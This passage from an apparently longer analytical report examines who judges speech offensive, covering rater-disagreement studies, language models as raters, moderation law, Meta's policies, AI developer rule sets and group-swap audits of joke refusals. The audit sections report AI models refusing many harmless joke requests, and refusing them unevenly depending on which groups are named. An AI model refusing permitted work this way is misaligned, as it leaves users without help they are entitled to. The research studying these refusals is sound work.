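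Weerasooriya and colleagues also ran nine classifiers on three million comments. Eight had the same design and differed only in the labeled data they were trained on. About 17.5 percent of comments were flagged by exactly one classifier, so whether a platform removed one of these comments would depend on which classifier it used. The datasets contained different texts and used different definitions, so differences between raters are not the only possible explanation for the classifiers' disagreement.

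*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the largest geographical comparison of the three, recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate 4,554 English comments. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups, such as Christians, Muslims or transgender people. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes and students. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries called it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region and the Chinese-influenced region of East Asia did not.

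A split like that may not reflect a regional culture. A comment could have as few as three raters from a region, so two people could make a majority. People within a region also disagreed a great deal. North Americans agreed with each other only slightly more than with people elsewhere, scoring 0.14 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Do current models match some groups better?

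Companies now often use language models in place of human raters, so it matters whose ratings the models reproduce. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 models with downloadable weights, all much smaller than the leading systems. The models rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales. The researchers compared the distribution of each model's likely ratings with that of each group of people, using a similarity score from 0 to 1.

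Most of the models matched white raters better than Black or Asian raters. Among models trained to follow instructions, as assistants are, the average gap between white and Black raters was 0.047, about the effect of moving a fifth of the ratings by one point on the scale. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

Telling a model whose point of view to take can make its ratings match that group's less closely. When Occhipinti and colleagues told the instruction-trained models to rate comments as a Black person would, the match with Black raters on offensiveness worsened by 0.074. Black raters found the comments more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Asked to answer as a woman, the models raised their ratings by 0.039, although women's real ratings were almost exactly average. The models seem to have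 applied a stereotype that these groups are easily offended.

Other researchers have found much less of a pattern. Brown and colleagues compared three models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with human raters on four datasets. The estimated probability that a model would agree with one group over another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among raters about a text was a far better predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) similarly found that race had inconsistent effects across five datasets with about 220,000 ratings, and that factors such as the difficulty of the text explained more.

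These results conflict less than they seem to. Occhipinti and colleagues took their Reddit comments and emails from the same collection that Brown and colleagues used for two of their four datasets. On those two, Brown and colleagues also found that models agreed more with white raters, but on a third dataset the models agreed more with non-white raters. The tilt toward white raters may therefore partly reflect one collection of texts and a few hundred raters. The teams' findings on education appear to conflict despite the shared comments. Brown and colleagues found the models less likely to agree with college-educated raters about offensiveness, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues, combining all three of their tasks, found the models closest to college-educated raters.

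Neither team tested the strongest models, but *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) included several of that spring's leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages and looked for traits that the models repeatedly put together, such as being non-binary and working in the arts. Then 247 people in Britain and the models themselves rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

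The models' judgments of whether an association was harmful or benign matched the human panel's in 77 percent of cases. The panel judged 666 of the 784 associations benign, so labeling every association benign would have matched its judgments about 85 percent of the time. The correlation of 0.64 between the models' and the panel's numerical ratings is better evidence that the models' judgments of harm resembled the panel's.

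Models rated associations involving gender as more harmful than the panel did, and those involving religion, politics, income or education as less harmful. If they judged posts the same way, they would be stricter than the panel about the changing-room dispute and more lenient about the satire. They may well not, because a stereotype in a story differs from a political argument or a joke about doctrine. The study also pooled the panel's answers, so the comparison cannot show which people in Britain the models resembled.

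### Do opponents want to remove different things?

People can find a post offensive without wanting it removed. In Weerasooriya and colleagues' general sample, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove only 23 percent of the comments they found offensive, and Independents 17 percent. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analyzed the judgments of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments. Women were slightly more likely than men to want a given comment removed (33 percent versus 30 percent), even though they did not rate the comments as more toxic. A company that removes whatever raters call offensive has therefore not asked them whether they want it removed.

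When researchers ask people which posts should be removed, political opponents often agree more than they expect to. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of hostile posts that varied in target, author and severity. Both Democrats and Republicans were more willing to remove posts attacking Black or Jewish people than posts attacking white people. The main exception was posts attacking Palestinians, which only Democrats gave the same priority.

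The parties differed more over how much to remove. Democrats were typically 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove a post, and the gap reached about 25 points for dehumanizing language. Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove anti-white posts and underestimated how often they would remove anti-Black posts. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove anti-white and antisemitic posts.

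People outside the United States show similar agreement about very hateful posts. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and said they should be punished. About 72 percent wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author, and it made little difference whether the post attacked someone's ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. People who valued free speech over protection from harm were less likely to want this, as were people on the right in most of the countries. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, a study of Germans and Americans, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) also found that the type and severity of a message mattered more than its context.

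The agreement is weaker for other kinds of content. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed Americans false news headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted to remove a headline 69 percent of the time and Republicans 34 percent, and the gap persisted among people who accepted that the headlines were false. The parties also differ in their general attitudes, although the gap has narrowed. The share of Republicans who said internet speech should be uncensored fell from 67 percent in 2022 to 57 percent in 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 31 to 41 percent, according to IGC (2026), an institute at Florida State University.

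A platform can reasonably conclude that removing dehumanizing posts is less divisive than its users think. These surveys are much less useful for deciding about the changing-room posts, which contain no threats or slurs and concern a question on which the two sides actually disagree.

### Alternatives to a majority label

Developers can keep the information that a majority vote discards in several ways, such as training a model to predict each rater's or each group's judgments separately. For the post that ten people rated, such a model would predict that about 14 percent of the larger group and 100 percent of the smaller group would be offended. Davani and colleagues describe both kinds of model and note that one team that modeled groups ended up arguing against doing so.

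Another is jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. The developer decides what kinds of people sit on the jury and how many seats each kind gets. The model then predicts how each juror would rate the post and combines the predictions into a verdict. A jury with seven seats for the larger group and three for the smaller would clear our post, and one with five seats each would probably find it offensive. The predictions need to be based on real people's ratings. Given what Occhipinti and colleagues found, a developer who told a language model to play each juror might fill the jury with stereotypes.

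The system could also report the spread of opinion instead of a verdict. Occhipinti and colleagues describe a Reddit comment that attacked "pseudo-religious" men for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men rated it, and all chose the second or third point on a five-point scale. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the midpoint and one found it very offensive. The average rating was the same for both groups, so reporting only averages would have hidden that the women were much more divided.

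The main objection to all of these methods is that someone still has to choose whose view counts, whether by deciding which group's prediction to act on, how to divide the jury seats, or what share of offended people is enough for removal. The table uses the ten raters and the changing-room votes described earlier to show how much depends on that choice.

| Rule for removal | Post that offends 1 of 7 and 3 of 3 | By-sex post (0 of 7, 3 of 3) | By-identity post (7 of 7, 0 of 3) |
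|---|---|---|---|
| Most raters find it offensive | Keep (40%) | Keep (30%) | Remove (70%) |
| Most find it offensive, with groups weighted equally | Remove (57%) | Tie (50%) | Tie (50%) |
| Most of either group find it offensive | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Most of both groups find it offensive | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Making the raters representative of the population doesn't avoid the choice either. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 moderators with different memberships, in which a randomly chosen member's real judgment decided each comment. They measured how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10 to 90 percent, the reduction for women fell from 22.5 percent to 12 percent. When the team matched the American population, Black users still got a smaller reduction than any other racial group. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did as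 well as everyone else only when they held more than about 40 percent of the seats, or about 70 percent when five moderators voted on each comment.

Chen and Lee's measure counts only the toxicity that moderators remove, so a team that deleted every comment would score 100 percent for every group. A fair comparison would also have to count the comments that each group wanted to keep. Without that count, the result is incomplete evidence for giving small groups extra seats to protect them equally.

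Someone also has to decide which groups the jury should represent. Sap and colleagues' results suggest that a jury balanced by race could still be unbalanced in its beliefs. In the satire case, a jury with seats for every religion might have none for people who have left one, and then no juror would share the former member's experience.

No method of counting is neutral, as the objection says, but some are worse than others. A majority label discards the disagreement before anyone can consider it, whereas separate predictions let a company see the split, send the post to a person, or change the weights without collecting new labels. Requiring most of each group to object also treats the two changing-room posts alike, however many raters each side has. But that rule would keep a post that dehumanized the smaller group if most of the larger group didn't object.

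All the rules in the table count offended people, which, much like adding up distress, does not show whether a post harms anyone. A company could instead ask raters whether a post breaks a written rule, such as a ban on comparing people to animals. Raters would still disagree about some posts. Sap and colleagues point out that they do so even when researchers give them a definition of hate speech. But they would be disagreeing about what the post says, and whoever wrote the rule would decide whose view counts, whether that was the company or members of the public who had deliberated over it.

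## Rules that courts, platforms and AI developers apply

Most written rules about offensive speech forbid attacks on people but permit criticism of what they believe or do. A rater or model applying such a rule has to decide whether a sentence is about believers or their belief, which is usually easier than estimating how upset anyone will be.

### Attacking people and criticizing ideas

Under Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, users may not post direct attacks on people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religious affiliation, sex or gender identity, but they may generally attack "concepts or institutions". The distinction fits Feinberg's account of harm as a setback to interests, since a doctrine has no interests. It also leaves people free to argue about which doctrines are true.

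A rough way to tell whether a sentence targets a belief or the people who hold it is to ask whether it would still make its point if nobody held the belief. A joke about a god who floods the world and then regrets it would still work, but a joke that nobody who believes the creation story should handle a company's accounts would not, because it is about the believers.

Religion fits the rule awkwardly because it is both a set of claims and a protected characteristic. For many believers, faith shapes whom they marry, what they eat and how they expect to be buried, so contempt for it feels like contempt for them. But if being central to someone's life made a belief immune from criticism, the most devoted people would be the hardest to criticize. A former member of the religion, who may have lost her family over her disbelief, could claim the same immunity, so centrality can't settle a dispute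 between her and a believer.

Someone who wants to drive a minority out of town can exploit the distinction too, by writing "the religion" when he means its followers. Meta therefore also forbids attacks on a group's beliefs or practices that would probably contribute to imminent injury to the group's members, or to intimidation or discrimination against them. Its reviewers consider, for example, whether an election or a conflict has raised tensions and whether the group has recently suffered violence.

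The distinction works least well when the disputed idea is about who somebody is. A person who writes that only sex makes someone a woman may consider this a view about biology or the meaning of a word, while a trans woman may read it as a denial that she is who she says she is. One can reject the Catholic doctrine of the Eucharist without denying that anyone is a Catholic, but the idea and the person are much harder to separate in a dispute over who is a woman. Some women on the other side say that if gender identity decides who is a woman, they lose the word for the group they belong to by sex. If denying an identity counted as an attack, each side could report the other's definition.

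### Religious offense in European law

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it when necessary for aims such as protecting morals or the rights of others.

The Court's best-known statement about offense comes from *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren with frank advice about sex, and an English court convicted him under the obscenity laws. The Strasbourg judges said that freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but they ruled against Handyside because they thought national authorities were better placed to decide what the protection of morals required. The Court calls the room for judgment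 it leaves to those authorities a "margin of appreciation".

The Court gave Austria that room in *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994). An arts cinema in Innsbruck planned to show *Das Liebeskonzil*, a film in which God is a feeble old man who needs the Devil's help to punish humanity with syphilis. The Catholic diocese complained, and the authorities seized the film before the public could see it. The Court upheld the seizure by six votes to three. It reasoned that believers have a right to respect for their religious feelings, and that speakers should avoid expressions "gratuitously offensive to others".

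Feinberg's test would have favored the cinema, because viewers had to buy a ticket and the advertising made clear what kind of film it was. The majority instead thought the advertising had told the public enough about the film for the showing itself to cause offense. That reasoning comes close to restricting speech because of bare-knowledge offense. The majority also gave weight to the fact that most people in the region were Catholic. The three dissenters pointed out that nobody would see the film unwittingly.

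In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), a woman gave seminars on Islam at an institute run by the right-wing Freedom Party. Discussing Muhammad's marriage to Aisha, she asked what to call it if not pedophilia. An Austrian court fined her 480 euros for disparaging religious doctrines, and the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that this did not violate her freedom of expression. It accepted the Austrian courts' view that her judgment lacked a sufficient factual basis, because marrying a child did not show a general sexual preference for children. It also accepted that the fine helped preserve religious peace. A strict rule that allows attacks on ideas but not on people would probably have protected her, since she was talking about a religion's founder, unless her real target was Muslims today.

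These decisions allow states to punish religious offense but don't require them to, so the former member's satire could be lawful in one country and criminal in another. They also concerned statements to the public, not a draft in a private chat. If she published the satire in Austria, the outcome would depend largely on whether judges considered it a contribution to debate or gratuitous offense. The Court has sometimes deferred less to states. In *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), it ruled for a pop singer whom Polish courts had fined for telling an interviewer that the Bible's writers were under the influence of wine and drugs. It found that the Polish courts had not shown that her remark was likely to stir up hatred or disturb religious peace.

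European law comes closer than most rules to weighing two groups' rights against each other. But in the Austrian cases, the Court counted Article 9's protection of religious freedom only on the believers' side. Article 9 also protects the freedom to change one's religion, so a former member could invoke it too. The Austrian decisions contain no guidance for a judge when both sides rely on the same right.

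### The American bar on viewpoint discrimination

The US Supreme Court gives offended people much less protection. Simon Tam named his Asian American rock band The Slants to reclaim a slur, and the trademark office refused to register the name under a provision that barred trademarks disparaging people, institutions or beliefs. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that "giving offense is a viewpoint," and the Court unanimously struck down the provision because it discriminated by viewpoint.

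Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, rejected the government's argument that the provision was neutral because it protected every group equally. He reasoned that a law that stops all sides from disparaging each other still lets everyone express approval, so it favors one kind of opinion over another. By the same reasoning, an assistant that refuses to satirize any religion treats religions equally but favors believers, who can still ask it for a hymn, over former members who want satire.

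Tam's case also shows how a rule against disparagement can restrict the people it was meant to protect. The trademark office was trying to spare Asian Americans from a slur, but the applicant it refused was an Asian American who wanted to weaken the slur by using it.

No American government could punish the former member for her satire, including the accounts joke, but the First Amendment does not bind private companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show are generally its own expression, so Meta may set stricter rules than Congress could. American law rarely weighs one group's distress against another's, because offense alone is not grounds for restricting speech. Someone who wants speech restricted must show that it falls into a narrow category, such as true threats or incitement to imminent violence.

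### Meta's exceptions for sex and gender

On January 7, 2025, Meta loosened its Hate Speech policy and renamed it Hateful Conduct. It deleted a rule against denying that a protected group exists. It also deleted a sentence explaining that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and may promote violence.

Meta still forbids calls to exclude people because of a protected characteristic, but it now makes a public exception for spaces "commonly limited by sex or gender", such as restrooms, sports leagues and some schools. Users may also argue for keeping one gender out of military, police or teaching jobs, and may argue on religious grounds for keeping people out of these jobs because of their sexual orientation. Another exception lets users call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta says it allows this because such claims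 are made in "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality".

Under these rules, both posts in the two-reports case stay up. Changing rooms are commonly limited by sex, so the by-sex post falls within the exception, and the by-identity post doesn't call for excluding anyone. Meta would remove the by-sex post if it said that trans women are sexual predators, because Meta forbids that accusation against any protected group.

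The exception for insults is less even-handed, although it formally covers men and straight people too. In practice, a Christian who opposes admitting trans women to women's changing rooms may call them mentally ill, but a trans woman may not call Christians mentally ill for being Christian. She could say it about people who share his opinion, because an opinion is not a protected characteristic.

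In the satire case, Meta would leave up most of the former member's jokes because they concern doctrine. The accounts joke would probably break the rule against limiting a religious group's access to the labor market. Meta's exception for satire applies only when the joke mocks the forbidden idea or attributes it to someone else to criticize them. The former member could therefore keep the joke up by rewriting it to mock an employer who refuses to hire believers. The policy has no rule for weighing how much the satire matters to her, or for deciding what to do when two groups each say that the other's post endangers them.

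### The Oversight Board's decision on two videos

In April 2025, the Oversight Board faced a real dispute much like the two-reports case. Its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) concerned two videos posted in 2024 by an influential account known for its hostility to trans people.

In the first, a woman filmed herself confronting a trans woman in a women's bathroom at an American university. She said she paid a lot of money to be safe in the bathroom. The trans woman answered that safety there was important to her too. Viewers could identify her, and the caption called her a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asked why "this" was tolerated. The post had about 43,000 views, and nine users reported it.

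The second video showed a trans girl winning a state-level track championship while some spectators disapproved. The caption named her, although she was a minor, and called her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". The video had about 140,000 views and one report. Meta left both posts up, and two users who appeared in neither video appealed to the Board.

A majority of the Board upheld Meta's decisions. All members agreed that the posts complied with the new Hateful Conduct policy, but they disagreed about whether the posts had complied with the policy in force when the account posted them. The majority thought that saying someone "thinks" she is a girl may be rude, but does not assert that trans people don't exist. They also found no call for exclusion, because the woman with the camera had asked, "Do you think that's OK?" and had not told the other woman to leave. The minority thought the captions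 portrayed all trans identities as a delusion, and that in context the posts plainly argued for keeping trans women out.

The Board also applied international human rights law, which Meta has committed to respect. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on speech must rest on a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. A restriction is necessary only if it can be shown that the speech is directly and immediately connected to the threat and that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Members used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a United Nations document, to judge whether the posts amounted to incitement.

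| Factor | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Trans people face discrimination and violence, but coarse posts about policy don't in themselves incite it | Violence against trans people is getting worse, so Meta must take extra care |
| Speaker | Influential and provocative, but with no formal authority over followers | Has a large following and links to earlier harassment and threats |
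| Intent | No sign of advocating harm; human rights law allows access based on sex | Deliberate attacks on two identifiable people and on trans people generally |
| Content | No call for violence or discrimination, even an indirect one | Misgendering, and a stereotype of trans women as a sexual threat in bathrooms |
| Reach | Doesn't turn the posts into incitement | Over 180,000 views and reactions, and hundreds of hateful comments |
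| Likelihood of harm | Neither likely nor imminent | Such posts make violence more likely, and waiting until it is imminent would be too late |

The majority concluded that removing the posts would not be necessary. It thought that suppressing prejudice drives people to platforms where everyone agrees with them, and that Meta could try milder measures, such as no longer recommending the posts. Some members of the majority added that Meta could adopt a stricter rule against misgendering if it enforced the rule consistently, but they didn't think human rights law required it to.

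The Board noted that both women had invoked safety, but it never weighed their claims against each other. It treated the trans woman's safety as something the post might damage. The majority considered bathroom access a matter that people must be free to debate publicly, while the minority thought the video repeated a stereotype used to intimidate trans women. Under the necessity test, the Board compares a speaker's freedom with the risk to the people she speaks about, which doesn't easily account for a speaker who says she is in danger herself. This gap probably made no difference here, because removing the video would not have made the woman who filmed it less safe. The gap could matter if a post warned people about a specific threat.

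The minority's argument seems stronger for the athlete than for the debate about bathrooms, because a post that names a child gives its audience a specific person to target, while harm from a general climate of hostility depends on what many other people decide to do.

### Who has to complain

Meta removes "claims about gender identity", including misgendering, under its separate bullying and harassment policy. But a private adult gets this protection only if she reports the post herself. Meta told the Board that the bathroom post would have broken the rule if the trans woman had reported it, although Meta would still have kept it up as newsworthy.

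Self-reporting counts the distress of the person a post targets but not that of strangers, much as Dworkin wanted to exclude external preferences. It also keeps Meta from removing banter between friends because an outsider disliked it. But the target has to find the post before she can report it, and because Meta merges multiple reports of the same post, her report may get lost among those from strangers. The Board recommended that Meta let users name trusted accounts to report for them, and that Meta identify the report most likely to come from the target.

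Minors don't have to report for themselves, but they lose this protection if Meta considers them "voluntary public figures". Meta put the athlete in that category partly because she had given an interview to a school newspaper. The whole Board agreed that the interview wasn't a good enough reason. The majority still accepted the label because she had already had press attention and had chosen to run in a championship that draws crowds and reporters. The minority answered that this makes a child in her position choose between giving up her sport and putting up with harassment.

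The Board also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, since it suggests that being trans is an ideology and not an identity. The distinction matters because the policy lets users attack ideas but not people. Meta answered on its case page, *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, last updated June 2025), that explaining its rules clearly may require language that some people find offensive. It said it was "assessing feasibility" on all four of the Board's recommendations. The advocacy group GLAAD reports that this was still Meta's answer about the word in March 2026, and the policy still contained it in late November. Meta must follow the Board's decisions about individual posts but not its policy recommendations, as The Advocate notes.

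### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Board has since found that popular AI models refused to write political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). It asked AI developers to uphold human rights standards, but for now they mostly write their own rules.

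The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits models from ever generating hateful content targeting protected groups, including slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". This is a hard rule, which OpenAI calls a root rule. Most of the examples are easy cases. The model should decline to list reasons for putting Christians into camps, and it should write an ad for a roommate but leave out "no white people". It should also write a paragraph condemning conversion therapy, and the sample answer again distinguishes people from ideas by adding that the criticism concerns the practice and not any religion or group.

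Under OpenAI's rules, the model should by default explain the main views on contested moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. It should give the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence is. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, which the model should plainly call wrong. If a user asks for one side's case, the model should generally write it, and it shouldn't impose an objective point of view on creative work.

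The former member should therefore get her satire of the doctrines. She should also get the accounts joke unless it "demeans" believers, in which case the root rule outweighs every default in her favor. Even then, she could write the joke herself and have the model translate it or correct its grammar. OpenAI allowed limited changes to text that a user supplies, even if the model could not have written it, because a user who already has the text gains little from having it translated. The rule therefore does not stop the joke from reaching believers.

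OpenAI also told models to apply the same standards across similar situations, which would rule out mocking one religion's creation story while refusing to mock another's. But the October 2025 text had no procedure for rival harm claims. Its closest instruction was that the model should "default to inaction" when two root principles conflict. For an assistant, inaction means refusing, which is what the former member says harms her.

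The October 2026 revision covers people outside the conversation somewhat more clearly. One of its five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Believers could cite either part of that value, but they and the former member probably have different norms about mocking sacred things, and the model would have to decide which are relevant. New guidance on context, including earlier conversations and memories, may help the former member. If that context shows she left the religion, the model has less reason to infer that she wants to torment its followers.

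Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also dropped most of its rules on style. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The old examples on hateful content had much the same weakness, since the answer about the camps is obvious to almost everyone.

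OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is sensible, but a rule against demeaning language doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide whether a joke about believers and bookkeeping demeans them.

### Anthropic's constitution and stated norms

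Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version's absolute prohibitions cover matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but not offensive speech. Anthropic asks Claude to judge most other requests by weighing advantages and disadvantages.

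Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a potential harm by how likely and severe it is, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly or only help somebody who then chose to cause it. Claude is also asked to weigh values including creative expression, political and religious freedom, fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response across all of them. It counts lecturing users, or refusing because of unlikely harms, as failures in their own right.

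This approach favors writing the satire. Most people who ask for jokes about the religion they grew up in are unlikely to be planning harassment, and anyone who is could write the jokes without Claude. The accounts joke is harder to decide, because creative freedom has to be weighed against protecting a vulnerable group, and Anthropic gives no fixed ranking of the two. Anthropic asks Claude to take objectors seriously and to act in ways that people with very different outlooks could reasonably accept, but there may be no version of the satire that both believers and former members would accept.

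Anthropic has published more specific norms for politics. Claude should be able to describe each side's position in terms its supporters would recognize, and to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. It could therefore help either author in the two-reports case write a better post. Claude should also prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible. This is difficult when the words themselves are disputed, as they were when the Board objected to "transgenderism". One side may see a phrase like "biological male" as a plain description, while the other sees it as an insult.

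Anthropic has trained Claude on character traits that include not generating rhetoric that could "sow division". A broad reading of this trait would count against nearly any satire and against both changing-room posts. Anthropic presents the traits as experimental and regularly revises them. Neither the trait nor the norms include a way to choose between a group that finds the satire divisive and one that says a refusal silences it.

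### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

The US government can set neutrality requirements for the AI models it buys, though ordering a company to make its chatbot neutral would raise First Amendment questions. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

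In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write both principles into contracts for language models, and they had until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give federal users a way to report answers that break the principles. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation and the agency cancels the contract, the vendor may have to pay to shut the system down.

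The policy would not prevent a federal model from writing the satire, since the former member would have prompted any judgments in it. But it doesn't require the model to write the satire, and an agency might have little use for a model that does. A rule giving small religions extra protection would be riskier for a vendor, because an official could regard it as an ideological judgment, though disclosing the rule might be enough to satisfy the order.

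The order does not address rival harm claims, and its idea of neutrality is disputed. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favor, and it lists "transgenderism" among the concepts involved. Its example of bias is a model's answer that users should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's October 2025 text contains nearly the same question, and the approved answer is that misgendering would be acceptable. That case is easy because nuclear war would harm everyone, including the person misgendered. In the changing-room dispute, a federal model would still have to use either "trans women" or "biological males", and the officials who wrote the order and their critics would probably disagree about which term is neutral.

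## Tests that swap one group for another

A model can protect some religions more than others even when the company's written rule protects them all equally. Auditors check for this with a group-swap test. They send a model the same request several times, changing only the group named or swapping the speaker and the target, and compare the answers. If the answers differ consistently, the group must be the reason, since nothing else changed.

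### How the test works

The auditor writes a template, a request with blanks for two groups, such as "Write a joke from a [speaker] about a [target]'s taste in music." She fills in the blanks, swaps the groups to make a second request, and sends both to the same model under the same settings. A person or another model then labels each answer as a refusal or not. One pair of answers proves little because a model's answers vary randomly and it can refuse by chance, so she repeats the test with dozens of templates and calculates the refusal rate for each order of the groups.

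Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, reduce the comparison to one number. If RR(A → B) is the refusal rate for jokes that a member of group A tells about group B, the asymmetric refusal rate is:

ARR = |RR(A → B) − RR(B → A)|

On average, four of the models they tested refused 73 percent of requests for a Christian's joke about a Muslim and 60 percent of requests for a Muslim's joke about a Christian. So:

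ARR = |73 − 60| = 13 percentage points

The vertical bars drop any minus sign, so the result would also be 13 if the models had been stricter about jokes at Christians' expense. An auditor has to report the direction separately. The number also doesn't show how often the model refuses overall. A model that refused 13 percent of jokes in one direction and none in the other would have the same ARR but would write far more jokes, and a model that refused every joke would get the best possible score, zero.

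### Jokes in both directions

Kim and colleagues wrote 80 templates. Half were benign, asking for something like a lighthearted joke, and half were openly malicious, asking the model to mock or attack the target. They filled the templates with 33 identities from ten categories, including religion, race, wealth and profession, and sent 48,400 of these requests to five models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supplied the requested joke, and a milder substitute counted as a refusal.

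The table gives the ARR, in percentage points, for some of the pairs with the widest gaps. In every row, the models refused more often when the second group joked about the first.

| Pair | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Physically disabled, able-bodied | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
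| Gay, straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Black, white | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Female, male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Jewish, atheist | 31.3 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

The largest gap, 67.5 points, means Claude refused 54 more of the 80 jokes when a wealthy person told them about a poor person than when the roles were reversed. But Kim and colleagues chose the widest gap in each category, so the gaps in the table are larger than those for a typical pair.

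The pattern closely resembles the comedians' rule about punching up and punching down, and it extends to pairs that few people would think to rank. Excluding Grok, the models refused an average of 47 percent of a lawyer's jokes about a janitor and 20 percent of a janitor's jokes about a lawyer. They refused 71 percent of an American's jokes about a Chinese person and 41 percent of a Chinese person's jokes about an American.

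Grok's gaps were mostly much smaller, though its gap between Black and white people was wider than Claude's. Kim and colleagues included Grok because its developer had trained it with fewer restrictions. A model that rarely refuses can't have a large gap, so Grok's gaps may be small more because it is permissive than because it treats groups evenly.

The models also refused in different ways. When a white person joked about a Black person, GPT-4o refused flatly in 62.7 percent of cases. When a Black person joked about a white person, it refused flatly in 25 percent of cases and offered a different joke in 47.5 percent.

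To find out how much the speaker matters, Kim and colleagues also sent requests that named only a target. They define the speaker effect as the change in the refusal rate when the request adds a speaker:

SE(A → B) = RR(A → B) − RR(B)

Identifying the speaker as blind lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average, while identifying the speaker as straight raised Claude's refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 points. So the gap reflects how the models treat the person telling the joke as well as how they protect its target. An assistant that works this way would base its answer to the former member partly on what she said about herself.

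These figures come from older assistants. Kim and colleagues tested 2024 versions of Claude and GPT, and the developers have since released models newer than any of the five tested.

### What the 13 points could mean

The gap between Christians and Muslims has at least two possible explanations, and they call for opposite remedies. Since half of the requests were benign and half malicious, each overall refusal rate is the average of two others:

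RR = ½ × (benign refusal rate + malicious refusal rate)

Even if the models refused every malicious request, they must have refused at least 46 percent of the requests for benign jokes about Muslims to reach an overall rate of 73 percent. By the same arithmetic, they refused at least 20 percent of the requests for benign jokes about Christians. Those are high rates for harmless requests, although some of these refusals may have been substitute jokes.

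The arithmetic doesn't settle where the gap lies. Both of the splits below would produce the published figures.

| Where the gap lies | Joke | Benign requests refused | Malicious requests refused | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the benign half | Christian about Muslim | 46% | 100% | 73% |
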